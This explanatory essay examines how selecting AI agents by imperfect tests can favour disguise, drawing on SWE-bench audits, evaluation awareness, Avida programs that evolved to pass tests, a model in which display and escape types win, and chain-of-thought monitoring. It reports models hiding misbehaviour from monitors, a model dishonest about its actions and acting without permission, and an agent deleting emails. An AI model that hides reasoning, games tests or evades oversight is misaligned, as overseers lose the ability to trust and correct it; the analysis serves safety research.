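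| Test | Flawed questions | Leaked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | At least 59.4% of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently | All three models that OpenAI probed reproduced the reference fix or exact details for some problems |
| SWE-bench Pro | About 30% of 731 public tasks | OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorised answers, and Artificial Analysis found models copying fixes from project histories |

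The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the difficult problems in the audit, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. The estimate for SWE-bench Pro combines two reviews. AI agents and a researcher marked 27.4 per cent of the tasks as broken, and a team of software engineers marked 34.1 per cent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, put the share of unsolvable cases at 15 to 24 per cent. The estimates differ, but all are large enough to affect which model wins.

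The most common flaw in SWE-bench Verified was tests that accepted only one particular implementation. In one problem, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name failed. Some tasks in SWE-bench Pro instead had tests so incomplete that an unfinished solution could pass.

To look for leaks, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt each of the three models over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them by accident, so another model checked the strongest cases. In earlier work, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had information about the parameter from the software's release notes.

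Flawed test questions can give variants that have seen leaked answers a larger advantage in selection. If a fair solver has almost no chance of guessing the required function name, a variant that has seen the original fix gains an advantage that skill can't match. A variant that remembered the answers to a third of the roughly 82 flawed questions would raise its score on SWE-bench Verified by about 5 points. A selection loop that used this test would copy that variant even if its rivals were better programmers.

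High scores can reveal such problems. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70 per cent, so at least 10 points of the top score would have come from broken tasks. That doesn't prove memorisation, because some of those tasks were too easy to pass, and a model can sometimes guess what a badly written test requires.

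OpenAI concluded that scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in programming ability, and it later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. It now favours new tests that experienced developers write specifically for AI systems. Its earlier audit also recommended protecting published test files with passwords and marking them with *canary strings*, unusual text that lets developers find the files and remove them from training data. These precautions help only if whoever prepares the training data looks for the marked files. In selection-based training, developers would also have to keep test questions out of the variants' notes, code and logs, because successors can get the questions from any of these.

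### New tests that a model can recognise

A variant may recognise that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*, even if the test is new, secret and used only once. Clues may include an unusually tidy situation, names that sound invented, or an opportunity to misbehave that looks too convenient. Evaluation awareness matters most in tests of conduct, where a variant can pass by behaving well only while it is being tested.

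Researchers measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a possible test, or by asking it to tell test transcripts from ordinary ones. They can also weaken the internal activity associated with suspecting a test and check whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Developers now often report these measurements in *system cards*, the safety documents released with new models. Results vary by model and test, but leading models can often recognise an evaluation. For instance, METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

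None of these methods gives a complete measure. A model may suspect a test without writing that down, and a model that mentions a test may still behave as it would have outside one. Models can also be wrongly told that a real situation is a test, as happened in Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations.

A held-out test that never influences selection does not directly reward variants for recognising it. But variants can gain this ability in other ways, such as from training data that describes AI evaluations. Selection on other tests may also favour variants that behave well whenever a situation looks like a test, and that habit would carry over to the held-out test.

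Even partial recognition of tests can hide rare harmful behaviour. Suppose a variant does something harmful in 1 per cent of real tasks. In 300 realistic test runs, the chance that it never does so is about 5 per cent. If it recognises 90 per cent of the tests and behaves well in those, the rate in testing falls to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of 300 clean runs rises to about 74 per cent.

If the variant never recognised a test, 300 clean runs would let the developer say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, or about 300,000 if the variant recognised nine tests in ten. These figures assume that the developer knows how many tests the variant recognises. If it might recognise all of them, no number of clean runs can rule out misbehaviour outside the tests.

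Repeating a test doesn't help with delayed behaviour either. A variant that misbehaves only after it gains a certain permission will pass any test that never grants that permission. A single-session test could also miss a goal that persists in an agent's notes, as goals did in Das and colleagues' experiments. Developers can run longer tests and vary the permissions, but they have to guess which conditions matter.

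More realistic tests can reduce evaluation awareness. A developer could build them from records of ordinary work so that they contain fewer artificial clues, but people would have to agree to the use of their records. A realistic test of dangerous conduct also needs convincing opportunities to do harm, and creating these by giving agents real access weakens the sandbox.

### What a test can certify about a successor

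A fresh held-out test can support a claim about one variant's average performance on similar questions under similar conditions. It gives no direct information about that variant's untested successors, which may have different code, notes or weights and, as in Harris's model, may hardly resemble their parent.

Developers can learn about successors they haven't tested by testing a random sample of what the copying process produces. If they test 300 successors from a large generation and find none with a particular fault, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of that generation has it, provided the test reliably detects the fault. The result does not cover the next generation, because selection will have changed the parents and may have changed how they write their successors. Developers who plan to release a later variant have to test that variant too.

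In the results from Recht and colleagues, scores fell but the ranking hardly changed, which shows that a test can rank models correctly while overstating their scores. A correct ranking is enough for choosing which of two agents to copy, but a developer deciding whether an agent is safe to release needs to know how often it will fail, and that depends on the absolute scores.

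## Removing unwanted variants with an imperfect test

When a developer deletes the variants that fail a safety test, a variant's fitness depends on its chance of passing as well as on its score. Any heritable trait that improves that chance can spread, even if it doesn't make the variant safer.

### Programs that played dead

This can happen to variants with no intelligence. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* includes a story from Charles Ofria, who works with a system called Avida. Like Tierra, Avida holds populations of self-copying programs in a computer's memory. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* reports that a generation of several thousand programs typically takes a few seconds. If a program performs certain tasks, Avida runs its code faster, so it also copies itself faster.

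As Lehman and colleagues tell it, Ofria was studying how programs cope with a high mutation rate. A lineage could do well by performing more tasks or by becoming robust, so that mutations did it less harm. Ofria wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up replication:

1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the software paused the run.
2. It measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment.
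3. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the software deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

Replication rates held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment gave every program the same inputs. The programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

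Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The programs now performed the tasks randomly, only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test.

This worked because the software tested a program only when it mutated, so exact copies of a survivor faced no further test. Suppose a task doubles the replication rate, and a program performs it with probability q. On average the program replicates 1 + q times as fast as an ordinary one, and it passes a test with probability 1 − q. If every program faced a test in every generation, its fitness relative to an ordinary program would be:

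**(1 − q)(1 + q) = 1 − q²**

This is below 1 for any q above zero, so performing the task would never give a program an advantage. With a single test, a program with q = 0.5 has a 50 per cent chance of deletion, but if it survives, its line grows 1.5 times as fast as an ordinary one in every generation. After ten generations, its line is on average 0.5 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 29, times as large as an ordinary one, even counting the cases where the program was deleted.

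Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors, so there was no longer a separate test for programs to detect. He could do this only because replication speed is easy to measure wherever programs replicate, whereas developers have no comparable measure of an AI agent's honesty.

Deletion produced a simple form of evaluation awareness in Ofria's programs, even though they had no concept of a test. Boudry and Friederich argued that an AI would need to be selfish already to have a motive for hiding its selfishness, but Ofria's programs hid their speed without any motive.

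### Why a stronger penalty can backfire

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models the same problem mathematically. Harris assumed that deception contributes to fitness, whereas in this model deception is advantageous because of the penalties people impose.

People classify each AI system as aligned or self-directed and reduce the number of copies left by those they classify as self-directed. The *penalty*, π, is the fraction of copies they remove, so a penalty of 1 amounts to deletion. The *error rate*, ε, is the probability of misclassifying either kind of system.

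The model has four heritable types. Each growth factor in the table is the number of copies a type leaves per generation, divided by the number a self-directed system would leave without a penalty.

| Type | What it does | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Uses all its resources to replicate | 1 − (1 − ε)π |
| Compliant | Gives up a fraction c of its resources to help people | (1 − c)(1 − επ) |
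| Display | Stays self-directed but spends a fraction c_D on appearing aligned | 1 − c_D |
| Escape | Spends a fraction c_E on replicating outside the channels people control | 1 − c_E |

The display and escape types always avoid the penalty, while the compliant type sometimes incurs it by mistake. The type with the highest growth factor eventually takes over.

Compliance beats open self-direction when (1 − c)(1 − επ) is greater than 1 − (1 − ε)π. Solving for the penalty gives a lower limit:

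**π > c / (1 − 2ε + cε)**

Helping people is costly, so a weaker penalty leaves self-direction more profitable. Compliance must also beat the cheaper of the two ways of avoiding the penalty. If k is the smaller of c_D and c_E, this gives an upper limit:

**π < (k − c) / (ε(1 − c))**

The upper limit exists because raising the penalty increases the harm each false alarm does to compliant systems, while the fitness lost to display and escape stays the same.

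In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance costs 0.10, display 0.15 and escape 0.20, and the error rate is 0.10. The lower limit is 0.1 / 0.81, or about 0.12, and the upper limit is 0.05 / 0.09, or about 0.56. They give growth factors for three penalties, and the formulas supply the last column:

| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 | Deletion (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 | 0.100 |
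| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 | 0.810 |
| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| **Winner** | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Display |

A developer could easily mistake the last two columns for success, because openly self-directed systems almost disappear and the pass rate rises. A fully compliant population would pass 90 per cent of its tests, because of false alarms, while a population of display types would pass all of them. If the two types start in equal numbers, display types outnumber compliant ones by about six to one after 50 generations at a penalty of 0.9.

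A milder penalty avoids this outcome but removes self-directed systems more slowly. With a penalty of 0.3, the ratio of self-directed to compliant systems takes about 13 generations to fall tenfold, while deletion cuts it eightfold in one. If a self-directed system could do serious harm in the meantime, a developer might reasonably prefer deletion.

### Better tests and costlier disguises

A more accurate test widens the range of penalties that favour compliance. With the same three costs, the range changes as follows:

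| Error rate | Penalties at which compliance wins |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Anything above 0.11, including deletion |
| 0.10 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.28 |
| Above about 0.27 | None |

Most of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. If false alarms fell to 5 per cent while the test still missed 10 per cent of self-directed systems, compliance would win at any penalty above 0.12. Reducing only the misses would barely change the lower limit and leave the upper limit at 0.56. Making a test stricter to catch more bad variants may therefore make matters worse if it also fails more good ones.

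Raising the fitness penalty for disguise also helps. For deletion to favour compliance, the penalties for display and escape must each exceed c + ε(1 − c), which is 0.19 in the example. The penalty for escape is already 0.20, so the developer would only need to raise the penalty for display from 0.15 to above 0.19. A wider variety of tests might do this, because a variant would need a disguise that worked in all of them.

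If appearing aligned lowers a variant's fitness no more than being aligned does, no penalty can make compliant variants outcompete deceptive ones. Ofria's first test probably came close to this case, since a program needed only to stop replicating when it received certain inputs. Whether the model supports deleting unsafe AI systems therefore depends mainly on how much good behaviour lowers fitness compared with disguise, which nobody has measured.

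The model also treats types as fixed, so a system can't comply under close supervision and switch to display elsewhere. Its costs are assumed and constant, although disguise might become easier as systems grow more capable. It leaves out learning, so display can win only if some lineage already has the trait, whereas a real AI system could learn to look aligned during training. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They disclose that AI systems helped with several of the derivations, but readers can check these two limits with a few lines of algebra.

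### When control ends

A developer who chooses a suitable penalty may get a truly compliant population, but it won't necessarily last. Lo and Zhao also consider what happens when people can no longer restrict replication. Compliance still has its drawbacks, but it no longer brings any advantage unless people favour helpful systems in some other way.

In their example, compliance costs 5 per cent of a system's copies in each AI generation, meaning one cycle of training and deployment. If a cycle takes six months, 50 of them fit into a human generation of 25 years. Over that time, the number of compliant systems relative to self-directed ones falls to:

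**0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08**

So if the two types start in equal numbers, about 7 per cent of the population is compliant after 50 cycles. The outcome depends heavily on how thoroughly people removed self-directed systems beforehand. If 99 per cent of systems are compliant when control ends, 88 per cent still are after 50 cycles, and 37 per cent after 100. If no self-directed systems remain and none arise by mutation, the population stays compliant.

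Lo and Zhao also simulated cases in which people kept giving helpful systems some preference. Over the first 50 cycles, systems chose the helpful action at least 87 per cent of the time on average, although selection favoured a long-run share for that action of only 20 to 48 per cent. The median time to approach those levels was 600 to 2,200 cycles. Good behaviour soon after control ends is therefore weak evidence that it will last.

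People could prevent the erosion by continuing to reward helpful systems. If they judge correctly 90 per cent of the time, a helpful system is 80 percentage points more likely to get a reward than a self-directed one. If helping reduces a system's copies by 5 per cent, a reward of 6.25 per cent more copies would offset the loss. People could also give helpful systems priority for repair after failures that affect a whole lineage. But if such failures occur in 2 per cent of cycles and helping reduces copies by 10 per cent, repair alone would favour helping at most 20 per cent of the time. Both policies depend on people still being able to distinguish helpful systems from display types, which the earlier test could not do.

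Control might also weaken gradually. Lo and Zhao suggest that to restrict AI, people need skills that don't depend on it, and that those skills take effort to maintain while AI works well. As AI systems fail less often, people have less reason to keep those skills.

Antibiotic resistance is similar in some ways. Resistance often slows bacterial growth, so resistant strains can lose ground once treatment stops. Display types would also lose ground to openly self-directed ones after penalties ended, because their disguise would still reduce their fitness but no longer help them. However, a laboratory can detect resistant bacteria by growing them in the presence of the drug, while the safety test can't distinguish a display type from a compliant system.

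### Keeping some evidence out of selection

Developers can avoid rewarding disguise by using a monitor whose results do not affect which variants are copied or how they are trained. A variant then gains no advantage by fooling the monitor. The monitor can still become less reliable by accident, if a trait favoured for other reasons also hides misbehaviour from it.

The main candidate is a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this text may reveal what training discourages a model from showing in its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. An automated monitor can read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious. But Lo and Zhao cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which models were put under strong pressure not to reveal misbehaviour in their reasoning, and learned to hide the misbehaviour instead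 of stopping it.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that address this problem. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI says that automated graders, the programs that score a model's work, should not see its chain of thought. This keeps graders from directly rewarding a model for making its reasoning look innocent.

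Indirect effects remain possible, because the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, and rewarding one can change the other. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the frontier scales of the time did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. This is reassuring about the methods OpenAI examined, but larger training runs could have a different effect.

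The separation can also fail by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had access to the reasoning in some training of recent models. The review assesses the evidence that this did not make the models harder to monitor, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Even so, developers need to check what each grader can read, because a policy alone won't keep the reasoning out of the reward.

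The September guidelines also make one warning sign part of selection. They advise developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds above which a model is blocked. If developers then train replacements until one stays below the threshold, they will favour models that suspect a test but don't reveal it, as well as models that don't suspect one.

### The cost of acting and of not acting

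A warning helps only if someone acts on it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, reviewers questioned the industry's reliance on reading models' reasoning and internal activity because "detection is not prevention".

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that inspects a model's internal activity as the model generates each piece of text. It passes possible problems to automated investigators, which also examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models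 it covers.

Such a pause can protect outsiders without changing what training rewards if the run later resumes from the same point. But if the interrupted attempt gets no reward, or the developer abandons the run, the monitor has affected selection.

Suppose that 20 per cent of possible training runs produce an honest model, 70 per cent produce one that cheats and says so in its reasoning, and 10 per cent produce one that cheats silently. The monitor flags only the models that say they are cheating, and the developer discards each flagged run and tries again until one passes. Two-thirds of the models that pass are honest, and one-third cheat silently.

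Cheating has fallen from 80 to 33 per cent, so the monitor was well worth using. But silent cheating has risen from 10 to 33 per cent, and the monitor can't detect any of it. Selecting among runs this way is much weaker selection than letting a grader read the reasoning throughout training, because the developer makes only one choice per run. It becomes stronger if the developer breeds from the survivors and repeats the process, especially if silent cheating also raises the score.

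In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found more deception than in its predecessor. The model was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes acted without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base model, which in breeding terms means discarding one offspring and keeping the parent. Rejecting one model creates little pressure to hide deception, but the pressure would grow if OpenAI used the same tests to choose among many successors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that models now need a safety review before they advance to each new stage, so such decisions may become routine.

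A warning is more useful if developers find out why the model misbehaved. If its reasoning shows that it passed a programming task by exploiting a faulty test, they can repair the test. Exploiting that flaw then no longer earns a reward for any variant, including those whose reasoning never mentions it. The repair still changes which variants are selected, but it doesn't favor those that leave cheating out of their reasoning. To check whether the repair worked, developers should look at the variants' code, since fewer warnings could mean only that cheating had become harder to detect.

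They can also ask outsiders to examine the training process. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. The assessors will examine several claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. They will have access to training data and to records of interventions in training, so they may be able to find out what earned a reward, which a model can't conceal by behaving well in a test. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

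## Competition between developers and open-ended search

Testing, monitoring and deletion are useful only while somebody decides what selection should reward and keeps to that decision. Competition between developers makes this difficult because customers, investors and governments decide which developers can afford to train another model, and so also select among their scoring methods. *Open-ended search*, which is meant to keep producing new variants and tasks without a fixed final goal, also makes it difficult because developers deliberately give up the fixed score.

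### How competition selects among scores

Suppose two companies breed coding agents. Company A selects agents by task score alone, while Company B uses the restricted index, which holds resource-grabbing constant. If the correlation between task score and resource-grabbing is 0.3, ten generations raise the average task score by 14.0 standard deviations at A and 13.4 at B, a gap that few customers would notice. If the correlation is 0.9, A still gains 14.0 but B gains only 6.1, so customers who want the most capable agent buy from A. B can go out of business or adopt A's scoring rule, and either way more of the next agents come from selection that doesn't limit resource-grabbing.

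Both companies set their own scores and controlled every copy, so Hendrycks's premise about competition could hold even in a fully domesticated population. Whether it does depends on how much safety costs and whether buyers can see its benefits.

### A model of the race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, analyse the choice between safe and unsafe development as an evolutionary game. Two developers race through W rounds of work towards supremacy in some field of AI, under these rules:

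- **Safe work** costs c per round and proceeds at speed 1.
- **Unsafe work** avoids that cost and proceeds at a speed s greater than 1, so the developer needs only W / s rounds.
- **Income** of b in each round goes to the developers in proportion to their speed.
- **The prize**, B, goes to whoever finishes first. Developers who finish together split it.
- **A setback** costs an always-unsafe developer everything, with probability p.
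- **Discovery** happens in each unsafe round with probability d, and customers then refuse the developer's product for that round.

A developer can always work safely, always work unsafely, or start safely and then copy its rival's last choice. Developers tend to imitate whoever earns more. This imitation acts as heredity, so a strategy can spread without any company failing.

In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the income. The average payoffs per round then reduce to the following, in units of B / W:

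| Developer's conduct | If the rival is safe | If the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | About 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − p) × s | (1 − p) × s / 2 |

Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and carries a 60 per cent risk of a setback. Two safe developers get a payoff of 0.5 each, and two unsafe ones get 0.3 each. A developer with a safe rival gets 0.6 by working unsafely. One with an unsafe rival gets 0.3 by working unsafely and almost nothing by working safely. Each developer therefore does better by working unsafely, whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both worked safely.

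Two thresholds follow from the payoffs. Developers do better all safe than all unsafe when:

**p > 1 − 1/s**

Safe conduct is the likelier of the two to take over the population when the payoffs in its row add up to more than those in the unsafe row, which requires:

**p > 1 − 1/(3s)**

At a speed of 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent.

| Risk of a setback | What pays developers best as a group | What spreads |
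|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |

Han and colleagues call the middle range the "dilemma zone". Developers there would benefit from an agreement, but it would not always hold without enforcement. If the risk is between 67 and 78 per cent, a developer loses by cutting corners when its rival is safe, so each would keep the agreement if it expected the other to. Below 67 per cent, a developer would gain by breaking it.

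Threatening to retaliate doesn't change the thresholds, because a developer that waits until after the first round to cut corners is already behind, and its rival takes the prize. The dilemma zone grows with more than two teams, because one reckless team is enough to win.

In a long race, income matters more than the prize, and the chance of unsafe development being discovered becomes important. Suppose income is 4 and safety costs 1 in each round. Without monitoring, always-safe developers have the advantage over always-unsafe ones only if the risk of a setback exceeds about 64 per cent. If each unsafe round has a 50 per cent chance of being discovered, always-safe developers have the advantage at any level of risk.

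The model includes only the developers. Han and colleagues define social welfare as the racers' average payoff, and setbacks fall on the unsafe developer or, in a variation, on all the racers. They conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in some races. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) likewise reports that punishing all unsafe conduct can lower welfare in some short races. Neither conclusion applies to an AI system that could harm the public, because the model doesn't count that harm. Nobody has measured s or p for AI, so the model can show how a dilemma arises but not whether developers are in one.

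### Whether customers reward safety

Competition can also favour obedient systems, because few people want an agent that ignores instructions. Boudry and Friederich pointed out that airlines became safer while competing fiercely.

Han's model already includes a version of this reply, because its customers refuse to buy from a developer they have found working unsafely. The lost income can be enough to keep developers safe in a long race, but it has almost no effect in a short one, where it is tiny compared with the prize. Han and colleagues found almost no effect in short races even when a developer that was caught lost its income in every later round. The reply is therefore stronger if AI is an ordinary market with steady sales than if developers believe that the first to succeed will win everything.

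A penalty that takes away the prize works better in a short race. In the example with a 60 per cent risk of a setback, safe conduct has the advantage once a regulator catches about 45 per cent of unsafe developers and bars them from the prize.

Customers must also notice the problem. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built with OpenClaw, an agent program. Its owner had told it to ask before acting, but it lost the instruction when its working memory filled up and began deleting the owner's emails. Security flaws are harder for customers to notice than deleted emails. OpenClaw reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry from which users download extra skills for their agents.

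Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Regulators and courts can punish such conduct afterwards, but passengers could not avoid an aircraft whose faults they didn't know about. Customers also have little reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people, such as a limit on what an agent may do to a stranger's computer.

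### What developers did in 2026

The clearest sign of competition changing a developer's rules came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped an unconditional promise from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the new version, Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

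The company replaced the promise with commitments that depend on its rivals:

- **If it has a clear lead** with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument**, it will match or exceed their level of risk reduction, and delay until it can.
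- **If one competitor has a much better safeguard** that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires a developer to delay during a close race with a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown, which is where a dilemma would be most severe. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

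In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change besides competition. It blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and said some of its planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

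Imitation had earlier helped safeguards spread. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Anthropic also reports that it introduced its current level of safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. Developers seem willing to copy a safeguard as long as it costs little.

In July, people inside the companies began asking for limits that would apply to everyone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories wanted the ability to slow development rather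 than an immediate pause, and they disagreed about whether slowing it would help. One Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response.

In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

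On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow down when safeguards can't keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day. Their proposals differed. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* says that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, while Elon Musk of xAI wanted competitors to review each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favoured a standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown. But governments also compete, and President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

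Anthropic went further on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called this very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a six-week delay would halve a three-month lead.

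These pauses are good evidence that developers can take some costly precautions despite competition. They are weaker evidence that such precautions will last, because the pauses were short and rivals have had little time to exploit them. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research runs continued during Anthropic's delay, though Amodei said the company would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

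Outsiders also can't easily check a pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date. It still accepts that there was some delay, because the company had disclosed one in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Yet the shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

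Amodei now wants federal law to cover all frontier developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's five principles as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing of the frontier. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. Companies that would slow down only if their rivals did would probably ask for binding rules, but a leading company might also ask for them because they would burden smaller rivals.

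Competition will probably first weaken the constraints that take time or make a product less useful. Resets and sandboxes are most at risk, because customers pay for agents that remember them and can use the internet. Held-out tests are also vulnerable because thorough testing delays a release, though a result that buyers trust can help sales. Replication limits are easier to keep, since few customers want an agent that copies itself without permission. The developer still sets the fitness score, but it has to produce something customers will buy.

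### From a fixed goal to a moving one

Developers sometimes drop a fixed goal because it can mislead the search. Suppose a robot in a maze is scored on how close it gets to the exit. The software may keep copying robots that run into a dead end beside the exit, even though the right path first leads away from it. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, call the intermediate designs that lead to a solution "stepping stones", and point out that nobody knows them in advance and they may not resemble the final solution.

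*Novelty search* ignores the exit altogether:

1. The software runs each variant and records what it did, such as where in the maze it stopped.
2. It compares this behaviour with an archive of earlier behaviours.
3. It copies the variants that differ most from the archive.
4. It adds new behaviours to the archive and repeats the process.

If a robot stops 5 metres from the nearest point in the archive, it might score 5. Once the archive includes that stopping point, another robot that stops there scores 0. The formula stays the same, but it doesn't favour any particular behaviour for long.

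*Quality-diversity* methods bring back a measure of performance but use it only to compare variants that behave alike. In MAP-Elites, the best-known example, the designer divides possible behaviours into a grid of cells, such as slow and fast robots with few or many legs. The software picks a variant from the grid, changes it, tests the offspring and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. The offspring enters that cell if the cell is empty or if the offspring outscores the current occupant. A poor variant can therefore survive and keep producing offspring if nothing else behaves like it. This preserves weak variants whose descendants may perform well, but it can also preserve a harmful variant that would have lost in a single ranking.

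The tasks can evolve too. *Minimal criterion coevolution* keeps one population of mazes and another of programs that solve them. A solver can reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze can reproduce if at least one solver solves it. The method doesn't rank the members of either population. The mazes gradually become more complex, but selection doesn't favor solvers that get better at a maze they have already solved, and the method rejects any maze that no current solver can solve, even if it is only slightly too hard.

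POET addresses both weaknesses. Its agents are neural networks that control a simulated two-legged walker, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The software keeps a set of obstacle courses, each paired with an agent.
2. It alters existing courses to make new ones, with different gaps, stumps or rough ground, and keeps those that an agent could probably learn to handle.
3. It trains each agent on its own course.
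4. From time to time it tries agents on other courses, and transfers an agent wherever it does better than the current one.

POET produced agents that could cross courses on which training from scratch and a gradual series of lessons aimed directly at those courses had both failed. Transfers between courses were essential. In this first version, people still limited the kinds of terrain that could appear, and each agent had a score on its own course. But the search determined which courses existed, so no designer decided what the final agents would be good at. Wang and colleagues argue that a truly open-ended process must eventually change the reward function as well.

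| Method | Which variants leave copies | What people still set |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Those that score best on one goal | The goal |
| Novelty search | Those least like earlier variants | How to measure difference |
| MAP-Elites | The best of each kind | The score and the grid of kinds |
| Minimal criterion coevolution | Any that meet the criterion | The criterion |
| POET | The best on each course | The range of courses and the score on each |

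### Survival as the score in Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve programs that compete to survive in Core War. In this 1984 game, programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory, typically 8,000 cells, and take turns running one instruction each. A warrior can crash an opponent by writing a fatal instruction where the opponent is about to run. The title comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that organisms must keep evolving just to keep up with their rivals.

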